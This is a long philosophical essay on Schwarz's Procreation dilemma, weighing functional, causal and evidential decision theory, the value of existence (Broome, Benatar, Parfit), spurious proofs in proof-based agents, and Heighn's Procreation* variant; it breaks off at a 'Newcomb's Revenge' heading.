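Parfit conceded that never existing wouldn't have been worse for him, so existing can be *good* for a person without being *better* for him. How good it is depends on the life. Parfit imagined Jack, whose life is only just worth living, and Jill, whose life is well worth living. Being alive is good for both of them, and much more so for Jill. McMahan (2013) also accepts this distinction between good and better. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Parfit still denied that never existing would have been worse for anyone.

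In 1999 the philosopher John Broome gave the best-known argument that living can't be better for someone than never having lived. Suppose it is better for a woman to live than never to have lived. Then it would have been worse for her if she had never lived. But if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for". So it can't be better for her that she lives.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) reply in *The Value of Existence* that the second step doesn't follow. "Better for" relates a life, the absence of that life, and a person. The woman exists, and the two states are abstract things that one can compare whether or not they come about. So the relation can hold as things actually are, and it follows that non-existence *is* worse for her than her life. It doesn't follow that non-existence *would have been* worse for her if she had never lived, because she wouldn't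 have been there to stand in the relation. They suggest that Broome's inference seems natural because people normally compare outcomes in which the person exists.

It may still seem unclear how never existing can be worse for the woman if she has no level of welfare there. The philosopher Melinda Roberts gives the non-existent a welfare level of zero, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject as nonsensical. They propose imagining a guardian angel who cares only about the woman's interests. The angel would prefer a good life for her to no life, and no life to a bad one, without having to assign any welfare to someone who doesn't exist. They admit that this analysis of "better for" is circular if acting for her sake just means choosing what is better for her.

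Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert, in a paper in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), think Broome's argument rules out too much. They imagine Connie, who doesn't actually exist but would have had a welfare of 20 in one possible world and 10 in another. Almost everyone would say that the first world is better for her. But if nothing can be better for a person unless that person exists, it isn't actually better for Connie. And if such comparisons must also hold in every world or in none, no world could be better than another for anyone who might not have existed, which includes everybody. Greaves and Cusbert suggest that "better for Connie" compares two possible lives and doesn't require Connie to exist. They conclude only that metaphysics doesn't rule out existing being better for someone than never existing, which seems right.

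The philosopher David Benatar accepts that existence can be compared with non-existence, and thinks existence is always worse. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* sets out his reasoning. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. For someone who never exists, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Non-existence is therefore better than existence with regard to pain and no worse with regard to pleasure. By this reasoning, even a very happy life is a harm if it contains a little pain.

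If the son adopted Benatar's ranking, he would value both lives below zero. With the childless life valued at −$100,000 and the life with a child at −$1,000,000, FDT would compare −$990,000 for having the child with −$1,000 for staying childless. But Benatar's argument can be challenged for counting the absence of pain as good when nobody exists to enjoy it, while not counting the absence of pleasure as bad in the same case. Broome's argument, if it worked, would also count against Benatar's, because never existing could be neither better nor worse for someone. And even if the son accepted everything Benatar says about the son's interests, he could still prefer to exist.

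Parfit's position is the most awkward one for a defender of FDT. On this view, existing is good for the son if his life is worth living, but never existing, which he gives up his happiness to avoid, would not have been worse for him or anyone else. The defender can still say that having the child satisfies the son's preferences about which world is actual. That is a less substantial gain than the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, which the player can spend.

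### The child and the father

In Procreation, it is the parent who is miserable. Schwarz doesn't say how the child's life would go. If the man cares about that, m already includes it, so it helps to split m into what his own life is worth to him, say $100,000, and a further amount c for the child's life. The happy childless life is still worth $1,000,000.

If c is more than $900,000, followers of both CDT and FDT have the child. If c is below about −$90,000, followers of both stay childless, given Heighn's probabilities. The theories disagree only when c is between these values. Suppose the man counts the child's welfare equally with his own. If the child will have a happy life, c is $1,000,000 and m is $1,100,000, so followers of both theories have the child. But if the child's life will be worth only $100,000, perhaps because he faces the same choice and follows FDT, m is only $200,000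 and the theories still disagree.

Many people would not add up the child's happiness in this way. They accept the procreation asymmetry, which Frick defends in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. It holds that there is a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living. If the man cares about the child in this way, c can be negative but never positive. Counting the child's happiness could then remove an FDT follower's reason to have a child, but could never give a CDT follower a reason to have one. Earl also defends the asymmetry, but leaves open whether creating a happy person might be praiseworthy without being required, so the man could accept the asymmetry and still put some value on the child's happiness.

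*Pessimism and Procreation* adds that parents may be justified in creating someone who will be worse off for existing, if they have good reason to think he will approve of having been created. The son in Schwarz's case is such a person, since he is glad to exist, even miserably, and a child who resembled him might feel the same.

The calculation also leaves out the father. If FDT recommends having children, a father who followed it was made miserable by the son who is now deliberating. Suppose the son values his father's life as much as his own, using the same figures, and return to the version in which every other father was certain to have a child. A father who didn't share the son's choice and theory has the same life whatever FDT recommends, so his welfare cancels out. What remains is:

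- have the child: m + r × m
- stay childless: (1 − r) × h + r × h = h

Having the child is worth at most $200,000 (when r is 1), and staying childless is worth $1,000,000. The son therefore stays childless, however sure he is that his father followed FDT, because if he is never born, his father has the happy life instead.

Schwarz himself recommends this kind of remedy for CDT, pointing out that two prisoners who care about each other's sentences will cooperate without a new decision theory. Heighn objects that giving people different values only solves a different problem. By that standard, making the son more affectionate doesn't defend FDT in the original case. Schwarz's man cares about his own existence and happiness, and under FDT he should still give up the happiness.

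## The strict version: do the assumptions contradict each other?

Suppose the father faced the same choice as his son and certainly did whatever his son now does. In the earlier notation, r = 1, so under FDT staying childless is worth (1 − r) × h = 0, and the son should have the child if he ranks the miserable life even slightly above non-existence.

Some readers of Schwarz's essay assumed this strict version and argued that it makes no sense. If they are right, the strict version can't count for or against any theory, because nobody could be in it.

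### Three arguments from the comments

A commenter called artifax made two of the arguments in January 2019. In the first, the son reasons that if he stays childless, then his father did too, and he doesn't exist. A miserable life is better than not existing, so he should have a child. But he also knows that he exists, so "If I stay childless, I exist" is true, because its second half is true. Existing without the misery is better than existing with it, so he should stay childless. Since the son can prove both that he should have a child and that he shouldn't, artifax concluded that his world must be inconsistent.

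In a second argument, Artifax asks why the father accepted a miserable life. Presumably he reasoned about the grandfather as the son reasons about him, and the grandfather about the great-grandfather. But some ancestor must have been the first to face the choice. He had nothing to gain from a child who would make him miserable, so he didn't have one, and none of his supposed descendants exist. On this view, no follower of FDT can be in the son's position.

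In October 2022, James commented with an argument that used only one generation. The son's existence depends on what FDT recommends, but the father's did not, so the father had no such reason to have a child and would have stayed childless. The father's problem must therefore have differed from the son's, and James thought that any difference would break the link between their decisions.

Schwarz told James that he would want to see FDT properly applied to the case, "not some hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". His main reply to both readers was that the son isn't meant to be certain about his father. This is enough to save the original case, since people often have good evidence for things that turn out to be false. But it leaves open whether the strict version is coherent, which matters because Heighn's later variant, Procreation*, builds on the strict version.

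### Testing the double proof

The strict version makes three assumptions about the son, here in his own words:

1. I exist.
2. I exist only if my father had a child.
3. My father had a child if and only if I have one.

The three assumptions don't contradict each other, because all three are true in a family where the father and the son both have children. They also determine what the son does, since the first two imply that his father had a child, and the third then implies that the son has one too.

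| Step in artifax's argument | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| If I stay childless, I don't exist | Yes, from 2 and 3 |
| I exist, so I won't stay childless | Yes, from 1, 2 and 3 |
| If I stay childless, I exist | Yes, from 1 alone |
| Staying childless means not existing, so I should have the child | No |
| Staying childless means existing happily, so I should stay childless | No |

The "if" in the third row is a *material conditional*. A material conditional "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. The son is not going to stay childless, so every material conditional that begins "if I stay childless" is true, including "if I stay childless, I don't exist", "if I stay childless, I exist" and "if I stay childless, I am the king of France". The first two don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that he doesn't stay childless,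 which he had already worked out.

The error comes when artifax infers from these conditionals what the son *should* do. That inference relies on an unstated rule that he should compare whatever he can prove about each act and choose the better one. The rule is useless with material conditionals, because he can prove anything about an act he knows he won't perform. So the double proof is a reason to reject the rule, not the three assumptions.

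People making decisions normally use *subjunctive conditionals*, which concern what *would* happen. If someone standing on a roof has no intention of jumping and doesn't jump, "if I jump, I will float" is true as a material conditional, but "if I jumped, I would float" is false. Only the subjunctive conditional helps them decide whether to jump.

Artifax rightly says that the son's knowing he won't make a choice doesn't by itself prevent him from making it. He may be certain he will have the child and still want to know whether he has good reason to. A person offered $5 or $10 is in the same position if she already knows she will take the $10.

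### What each theory supposes instead

A follower of CDT evaluates "if I stayed childless" by changing his own act and holding his father's fixed. He would still exist and be happy, so he stays childless, as in the uncertain case. This conflicts with the strict version, in which an existing son always has the child. If we add a fourth assumption, that the son unfailingly does what CDT recommends, the four assumptions contradict each other. Such a son can't be in the strict version, though he can still consider it.

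A follower of FDT supposes a change in the output of a function that his father also computed. If that function returned "stay childless", he would never have been born. With Heighn's values, staying childless is worth $0 and having the child is worth $100,000, so he has the child, as the assumptions require.

EDT has a difficulty that it didn't have in the uncertain case. Its follower wants to know how well off he should expect to be, given that he exists and stays childless. But the strict version gives that combination a probability of zero. A conditional probability is normally a ratio:

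P(happy | exists and childless) = P(happy, exists and childless) / P(exists and childless) = 0/0

This problem does not arise when r is even slightly below 1. If the son exists and stays childless, his father must have been an exception, and the son is happy. Staying childless is then worth $1,000,000 whether r is 0.5 or 0.999999. At r = 1 there are no exceptions, so the ratio is undefined.

Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT so that its followers don't consider acts with probability zero. On that definition, the son has the child because it is the only option left. Schwarz objects that there is no reason to treat an undefined value as lower than a number. He adds that many people think probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event can be defined. But someone still has to specify the probabilities conditional on the son staying childless. Staying childless is worth $1,000,000 if he gives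 up the perfect match between his choice and his father's, but it could be worth nothing if he gives up his certainty that he exists.

Letting the son make an occasional slip doesn't help much either. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes an agent who will take the best act only if cosmic rays hit it. Taking the best act would then be evidence of damage, so EDT may recommend something worse. Suppose the son will stay childless only if he has a very rare kind of stroke. If the stroke would cost him $950,000 in other ways, then staying childless is worth only $50,000 to him, and he has the child. If the stroke is harmless, staying childless is worth $1,000,000, and he doesn't have the child. His decision now depends on the side effects of a stroke that he almost certainly won't have.

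### Agents that reason by proof

Researchers at MIRI had the same trouble with material conditionals when they tried to define agents that choose by proving theorems. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain it in *Embedded Agency* with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and that of its surroundings. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

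This looks foolproof, but an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove that *if* a statement is provable, then it is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the statement is provable.
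2. The agent will find the proof and, since 5 is more than 0, take the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, as a material conditional with a false first part.
5. So if the statement is provable, it is true.
6. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement.

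The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no logical error, and taking the $5 makes its conclusion true.

If this agent looked for short proofs first, it would soon find that $10 is more than $5, but in a more complicated world an agent that searches this way may still choose badly. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with discovering the problem, points out that a complicated world can lengthen the genuine proof without lengthening the spurious one. The genuine proof has to cover what happens after the better act, while the spurious proof can leave out that part of the world because the agent never reaches it.

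Each of the son's two conditionals has a false first part, like "if I take the $10 I get $0", and that is enough to make it true. But no decision theory implies that someone *would* get nothing by taking the $10, whereas FDT implies that the son would not exist if he stayed childless, and CDT implies that he would. Because each of artifax's conditionals has a subjunctive version that one of these theories implies, it is easy to mistake a dispute between the theories for a contradiction in the story.

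One of these proof-based agents can take the son's place. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT, in which the agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. It works down the list until it can prove that some act leads to the outcome it is considering, then performs that act. Suppose that, in its world program, the father runs the agent's algorithm and, if the result is "have the child", a son is born who runs it again. The happy childless life is at the top of the list, but the agent can't prove that either act leads there. The miserable life comes next, and the agent can prove that having the child leads to it, so it has the child.

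If the agent also has "I exist" as an axiom, it can prove that it will have the child. It can therefore also prove, vacuously, that if it stays childless it will live happily, which is the second half of artifax's double proof. Living happily without a child is first on its list, so it stays childless. But then the father stayed childless too, and the axiom is false.

This gives some support to FDT's practice of ignoring the observation that one exists, but only for agents that reason with material conditionals. A follower of CDT can accept that he exists without making every claim about staying childless provable.

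Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, examines a repair called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not perform some act. If it can, it performs that act immediately. A sound formal system proves only truths, so the agent never finds such a proof, and vacuous conditionals never mislead it. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a class of simple agents that know the order of their own search, only a strategy of this kind guarantees the best result. The repair is still unattractive, because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. It would be worse in the strict version, where the son would stay childless as soon as he proved from the three assumptions that he would have the child.

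Adding a little uncertainty also often fails. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it is in the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the usual way within that 95%. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related obstacle for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of proving them. Such agents never observe the results of acts they don't take, so experience may not correct a mistaken belief about those acts.

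An agent could get round this by occasionally trying each act at random. But a random act may have different consequences from the same act done as a matter of course. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might gain from a single unpredictable theft, but would lose the job by being the sort of person who steals. Similarly, the son would be happy if he stayed childless through a random slip that his father didn't share. But a follower of FDT wants to know what would happen if staying childless were the considered result of the reasoning that he and his father have in common, and he can't learn that from the slip.

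### Four families

The three assumptions are consistent, but they don't explain why the father had a child. Artifax's second argument and James's objection both concern this omission. Suppose everyone in the family follows FDT without error, a child would make each of them miserable, and they all value the possible lives as the son does. Whether such a family can exist depends on how it began and what its first member knew.

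| Family | Can it exist? | What FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Only a father and a son face the choice, and the father knows that he is the first | No | The father stays childless |
| The line of fathers goes back forever | Yes | Everyone has a child |
| The line has a first member, who doesn't know that he is the first | Yes | Have the child, if the chance of being the first is below m/h |
| The line has a first member, who knows that he is the first | No, on the usual reading | The first man stays childless |

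In the two-generation family, the father's parents had ordinary reasons for having him, and he knows that his birth didn't depend on what FDT recommends to someone in his position. He therefore compares $1,000,000 with $100,000, just as a follower of CDT would, and the son is never born. James is right about this family. If the father instead had a child for some other reason, perhaps because he wanted one, then he wasn't facing the son's choice, and a son who knew this would have no reason to make himself miserable.

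The endless line is consistent. A series without a first member isn't contradictory, as the negative whole numbers show. Artifax assumed that the regress must stop somewhere, which is true of human families because there haven't always been humans. In the endless line, every man has a father who faced the same choice with the same information, so a single output of the function settles what all of them do. If the output is "have the child", they all exist and each has a life worth $100,000, whereas if it is "stay childless", none of them exists. FDT therefore recommends having the child. Each father's choice explains his son's birth, although nothing explains why there is a line at all.

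The third family is the most realistic one that works. Nobody knows his place in the line, so everyone gives the decision function the same description and gets the same answer. Let f be the probability that a man is the first, judged without using the fact that he exists. If the output is "have the child", he gets m whatever his place. If it is "stay childless", he exists only if he is the first, and then he is happy:

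- have the child: m
- stay childless: f × h

He has the child if f is less than m/h, which is 0.1 with Heighn's values. This is the condition from the uncertain case, with 1 − f in place of r. If twenty men face the choice and a man thinks each place equally likely, f is 0.05. Having the child is then worth $100,000 to him and staying childless an expected $50,000, so he has the child. In a line of five, f is 0.2 and the expected value of staying childless rises to $200,000. He therefore stays childless, and the line ends with its first member, who is happy.

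None of these men can be certain that his father faced the choice, unless the first man is certain of something false. Schwarz's original wording allows for this. It also shows where James went too far. The first man's circumstances differ from his descendants', but their decisions are still linked because he doesn't know about the difference. In the line of twenty, he gives up $900,000 because of a father who never faced the choice.

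If the first man knows he is the first, he seems to be in the same position as the father in the two-generation family. He stays childless, and artifax's regress succeeds. A second man could exist only if the first didn't follow FDT or wanted a child.

Even this family is possible on a stranger reading. Just as the son sets aside his observation that he exists, the first man could set aside his observation that he is the first and ask which output would be best for somebody who might have been any of the twenty. If the function returns "stay childless" to whoever is first, that person has a one in twenty chance of a happy life and otherwise no life, a prospect worth $50,000. If it returns "have the child" to everyone, he is sure of $100,000. So the first man has the child, even though he knows his own birth never depended on it.

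The formula in Yudkowsky and Soares takes the agent's probabilities as given, so it doesn't settle whether those probabilities should include the possibility of having been one of his own descendants. A defender who wants the son to ignore the fact that he exists, but wants the first man to take into account that he is first, needs a reason to treat the two observations differently. One possible reason is that the first man could never have been anybody else, whereas the son might not have been born.

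### Supposing that FDT recommends something else

In the strict version, the follower of FDT has the child because he would not exist if FDT recommended staying childless. But FDT does recommend having the child, and mathematically it could not recommend anything else, so his reasoning depends on supposing something impossible. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, complained that there are no good models of how to do this, and he gave three specific worries.

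His first worry is about proof by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime accepts whatever follows, including contradictions, and so shows that the supposition is false. If a follower of FDT supposed something impossible in the same way, everything would follow. Schwarz's example is that if FDT recommended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million and a round square. Likewise, if FDT recommended staying childless, the son would be unborn, and he would also be alive and happy. This repeats the double proof with subjunctive conditionals. So besides replacing the material conditional, FDT needs a way of supposing something impossible without accepting all its logical consequences.

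The second worry is that supposing FDT returns the wrong output may make a person's probabilities incoherent. He would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that FDT does *not* return that output. He would then be certain of some statements but not of what they logically imply, which the ordinary rules of probability forbid. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from simpler principles, also covers FDT. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that suppositions leave a person's probabilities coherent.

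Third, if a man supposes that FDT gives different advice in one problem, it is unclear how much else should change, including its advice in other problems. In the two-generation family, I assumed that the advice to a father who knows he is the first can change while the advice to later men stays the same. If the two had to change together because the reasoning is so similar, James's father might be linked to his son after all.

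Schwarz suggests supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses A," which isn't impossible. Like supposing that the son runs a different function, this implies nothing about his father, so FDT would lose its distinctive verdict on Procreation.

The best reply to the first worry comes from how FDT performs its calculation. A follower doesn't derive every consequence of the supposition. He has a map of what depends on what, changes one entry, and recalculates only the entries that depend on it. In the strict version the map is small:

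- The function's output determines whether the father has a child.
- The father's act determines whether the son is born.
- The function's output also determines what the son does, if he is born.

Setting the output to "stay childless" makes the father childless and the son unborn, and the calculation stops there. The map has no connection leading from there to a happy son or a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these imagined situations to notes on scratch paper. The agent uses them to compare options and doesn't have to believe them or work out everything they imply. This also helps with the second worry, because probabilities for the few items on the map can be coherent as long as the map leaves out the arithmetic that would refute the supposition. Whether this is enough to rescue the claim about Joyce's theorem is a separate question.

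The reply works well for the strict version because the story states how the father's choice is connected to the son's. In other cases someone has to work out the connection, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding a method for this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even when it was written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to work out what its choice implies about algorithms that only partly resemble its own. They aren't sure that these questions have meaningful answers. A real son, whose father's reasoning only partly resembled his own, would need those answers before he could apply FDT.

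*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a case against one version of the idea that proofs can identify a supposition's genuine consequences, perhaps by counting only those with suitably short proofs. In this case, a statement passes the test although, intuitively, it would not be true if the supposition were.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT is no better off. In a deterministic world an agent can perform only one act, so a follower of CDT who imagines performing another is also imagining something that can't happen. If FDT's followers can't "control" what their function returns, then on this argument CDT's followers can't control what their bodies do. Schwarz answers that a follower of CDT who imagines taking one box imagines that his decision function returned "one box", not that it returned "both boxes" while his hand took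 only one.

That answer is harder to defend in the strict version. If the son's function returned "stay childless" and his father had computed the same function on the same input, then the father stayed childless too. To imagine staying childless and still existing, a follower of CDT has to suppose that he and his father were not running the same function. This is false in the strict version, but it is not mathematically impossible, since a son need not decide as his father did. A follower of FDT has to suppose that a mathematical fact is false, so CDT keeps an advantage, though a smaller one than the objection first suggests.

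## Same theory for father and child: which theory does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get, and Schwarz thinks FDT fails by that standard in Procreation. He writes that FDT's followers "have a much worse life than CDT agents". Under the values Heighn assigns, a living follower of CDT has a happy life worth $1,000,000, while a living follower of FDT has a miserable one worth $100,000.

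CDT's corrected lead of $901,000 in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* compares a CDT follower who takes his existence for granted with an FDT follower who doesn't. If both men's fathers probably followed FDT, each man had the same 99% chance of being born. The CDT follower can then expect $990,000 and the FDT follower $99,000, a gap of $891,000.

### Do the two men face the same problem?

Heighn accepts that followers of FDT have the worse life but denies that this counts against FDT, because followers of FDT and CDT face different problems. A follower of CDT chooses between a happy life and a miserable one, while a follower of FDT chooses between a miserable life and, most likely, no life at all. Heighn likens the comparison to criticizing CDT because followers of EDT make more money in Newcomb's problem than followers of CDT make in Parfit's hitchhiker. A reader of Schwarz's essay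 likewise objected in January 2022 that the payoffs in Procreation depend on which theory the chooser follows.

The hitchhiker analogy overstates how much the two men's situations differ. Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker have different options and stakes, but the two men in Procreation could be twins, one who follows FDT and one who follows CDT. A single decision by their father led to both births, and each twin can either have a child and be miserable or stay childless and be happy. The FDT twin has a child, and the CDT twin does not.

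Still, only the twin who follows FDT shares his father's theory. Schwarz holds the father's theory constant when comparing theories, giving everyone a father who followed FDT. Heighn thinks a proper comparison would instead hold constant the match between father and son, so that everyone's father followed the same theory as his son.

The same question comes up outside Procreation. Skalse (2021) describes how to construct a problem case against any decision theory. This might seem to show that, for every theory, there is a problem in which its followers do worse than followers of some other theory. One response is to deny that the two groups face equivalent problems. Skalse describes a standard of equivalence that would block the argument, but notes that adopting it would also affect how philosophers compare theories in familiar cases such as Newcomb's problem.

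### The child's theory and the father's theory

In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, the opening post of a public debate with omnizoid, Heighn also argues that the example can be turned against CDT. Heighn's version, ProcreationCDT, is the same as Procreation except that the father followed CDT. Heighn says that in this case followers of FDT stay childless and live happily, while followers of CDT also stay childless and so don't exist.

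To check this, suppose the father did face the choice, and that fathers do what their theory recommends 99% of the time. A father who follows FDT then has a 99% chance of having a child, and a father who follows CDT has a 1% chance. Suppose also that each son knows which theory his father followed.

| | Father follows FDT | Father follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Son follows FDT | 99% chance of being born, then has a child: $99,000 | 1% chance of being born, then stays childless: $10,000 |
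| Son follows CDT | 99% chance of being born, then stays childless: $990,000 | 1% chance of being born, then stays childless: $10,000 |

The right-hand column doesn't support Heighn's claim. A father who follows CDT stays childless whatever theory his child would have followed, because having a child would make him miserable. Neither son is likely to be born, and if one is, he stays childless and is happy.

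Heighn seems to have assumed that the FDT son exists, but inferred from the father's choice that the CDT son does not. Under FDT, the father's decision doesn't depend on the FDT son's, because the two used different theories. The son can therefore treat his father's choice as fixed, but his father most likely chose not to have a child.

So if both sons have the same kind of father, the son who follows CDT does better when the father followed FDT and equally well when the father followed CDT. The son who follows FDT comes out ahead only if each son is paired with a father who shares his theory. He then gets $99,000 (top left cell), while the son who follows CDT gets $10,000 (bottom right). Newcomb's problem has a similar payoff structure. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, but one-boxers usually find a full box and two-boxers an empty one.

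### Procreation*

In Heighn's preferred case, *Procreation\**, the son has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory as he does, whatever that theory is. Followers of FDT have children and live miserably, while followers of CDT stay childless, but almost none of them exist because their fathers stayed childless too. Heighn concludes that "FDT beats CDT in this dilemma".

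Heighn worded the case in two ways. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, the son believes that if he stayed childless, there would be a significant probability that he wouldn't exist. A follower of CDT would deny that, since he can't affect what his father did. If he did believe that his act would affect his own birth, CDT would recommend having the child, and the theories would agree. The later version, in the debate with omnizoid, concerns what would happen if the son's decision *theory* recommended staying childless. A follower of CDT can accept that his father would then probably have had no children, but he considers this irrelevant to what he should do now.

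### Counting a thousand possible sons

Suppose there are 1,000 possible sons who would follow FDT and 1,000 who would follow CDT. Each has a father who follows the same theory as his son and does what it recommends 99% of the time.

| | Sons born | Value of each life | Average per possible son | Average per living son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 990 | $100,000 | $99,000 | $100,000 |
| CDT | 10 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

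Followers of the usual form of EDT, who take their existence as given, get the same results as followers of CDT. FDT does better on average among everyone who might have been born, while CDT does better among those who were. Defenders of FDT and CDT can agree on every number in the table, so their disagreement is about which average to use.

Each average has a weakness. The average per living son does not reflect how many sons there are, so a theory whose followers almost never exist could score well if the few living ones are well off. A hospital could look good in the same way if it were judged only by the health of its surviving patients. The average per possible son assigns a utility of zero to the 990 followers of CDT who were never born. That makes sense for a son who cares about whether he might not have existed, but it is hard to say who has lost anything when a son is never born.

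In a January 2019 comment, Schwarz granted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he thought it a somewhat better test to compare how well the theories do in many different decision problems, regardless of how anyone came to face them. By that test, the problem that matters is the living son's, and selfish followers of CDT generally do better. Schwarz added that he couldn't prove his test was the better one.

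In a postscript, he said he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in Procreation. He is right about the original case. If all 2,000 fathers follow FDT, 990 sons of each kind are born, and the followers of CDT do better on both averages.

There are also cases in between. Suppose that a share s of possible sons have fathers who follow the same theory as they do, and that all the other fathers follow FDT. Then the averages per possible son are:

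- FDT: $99,000, whatever s is
- CDT: s × $10,000 + (1 − s) × $990,000

FDT has the higher average only if s is above about 0.91. So when there are fathers of both kinds, Heighn's result holds only if most sons follow the same decision theory as their fathers.

The count also leaves out the fathers, who exist whichever theory they follow. In the FDT families, 990 fathers are miserable and 10 are happy, for a total of $109 million. Their sons add $99 million, bringing the total to $208 million. In the CDT families, 990 fathers are happy and 10 are miserable, for a total of $991 million. Their sons add $10 million, bringing the total to $1,001 million. An engineer choosing one theory for both generations to maximize their combined utility would therefore choose CDT.

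That advantage disappears in a long line of descent. Ignoring exceptions, a line of CDT followers ends with its first member, who has a life worth $1,000,000. In a line of FDT followers, each man has a life worth $100,000, provided that nobody knows his place in the line. The FDT line has the larger total once it passes ten generations. So followers of FDT do better in Procreation* in one sense, but only if we add up the value of many miserable lives.

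### "You already exist!"

One reader of *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected to Heighn's verdict by saying "you already exist!" The man deciding in Procreation* is alive, so the chance that he would never have been born seems irrelevant to how well he does.

Heighn replied that his existence, and the fact that he decides as his father did, imply that he will have a child and therefore doesn't follow CDT. Heighn added that "Should I procreate?" is a slightly misleading question, since the person asking might not exist. If we assume he does, there isn't much left to decide.

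This reply works only if father and son are certain to match, so that no follower of CDT could be alive to face the choice. But Heighn's numbers leave a 1% chance of a mismatch, so ten of the thousand followers of CDT are alive. Each of them can truly say that he exists and follows CDT, and that staying childless will make him happy. A follower of FDT who exists also still has a choice to make, because he and his father may not match.

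A reader of *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* suggested that the two sides may just care about different things. In cases like these, followers of FDT are usually portrayed as valuing all copies of themselves equally, and followers of CDT as caring only about the copy they find themselves to be. On this view, the dispute over which theory is more rational is mostly about words. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, agreed in part but thought the dispute was still partly substantive, because a follower of CDT who could rewrite himself would have an incentive to stop following CDT. Another reader objected that an agent's values come from its utility function, not its decision theory.

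The objection is correct about the definition of FDT, but it doesn't settle which average to use. Although the son's utility function ranks a miserable life above none, it doesn't determine whether a living man should still give weight to the possibility of not having been born.

### What makes a problem fair?

Schwarz imagines someone who gives FDT followers a choice between bad and worse options while offering great ones to CDT followers. In such a world, an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that follows FDT. Artifax, in a comment under the essay, accepted this but did not think it counted against FDT, because someone could do the same to followers of any theory, and no way of deciding would protect them.

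Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds by claiming only that FDT performs at least as well as CDT and EDT, and often better, in every "fair" dilemma. A dilemma is fair if the agent has accurate beliefs and nothing affects the outcome except what she does, or would do, in "the dilemma at hand". Newcomb's problem is supposed to qualify because the predictor rewards an act, not a theory.

In the debate with omnizoid, Heighn says that Procreation isn't fair because it punishes people for following FDT "in the first place", and not for what they decide. Taken literally, that is wrong, because the father doesn't know what theory his son will follow and treats the twins exactly alike. Omnizoid similarly says that nobody punishes the son for his theory. He does badly because FDT tells him to act in a way that is bad for him.

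A better argument for Heighn's conclusion starts with two sons who both stay childless, one because FDT recommends it and the other because CDT does. If FDT recommended staying childless, the first son's father would probably have stayed childless too, so the son would probably not exist. The second son's father also followed FDT, but that son's own choice doesn't depend on what FDT recommends. If FDT recommends having children, he exists and is happy. So two sons could behave the same way and get different outcomes, which makes the case unfair under the definition.

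That argument assumes FDT's account of what depends on what. A follower of CDT would say that Procreation is fair, because once the sons are alive, each will be happy if he stays childless and miserable if he doesn't, whatever his decision theory.

Schwarz makes this objection to the definition in general. If "depends" means evidential dependence, then EDT will often do better than FDT, and defenders of EDT will say this is the right standard. Defenders of CDT will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the agent's winnings also depend on what is already in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which followers of FDT get more utility in the long run in many fair problems, though not all. But he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT, and that there is no independent standard by which FDT always does best.

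Heighn's complaint about Procreation closely resembles one that causal decision theorists make about Newcomb's problem. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, Erica, a one-boxer, asks Chloe, a two-boxer, why she isn't rich if she is so smart. Chloe answers that it is unfair to compare the long-run riches of people who had different opportunities, since one-boxers usually choose in front of a full box and two-boxers in front of an empty one. If Heighn can excuse followers of FDT because they had only bad options, Chloe can excuse followers of CDT for the same reason.

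Heighn can answer that Chloe's options are bad because of what she chooses, whereas the options in Procreation are bad because of the theory the father followed. But Chloe doesn't accept that her choice has anything to do with the contents of the box. So this answer will persuade only someone who already agrees with FDT, or perhaps EDT, about Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's Revenge

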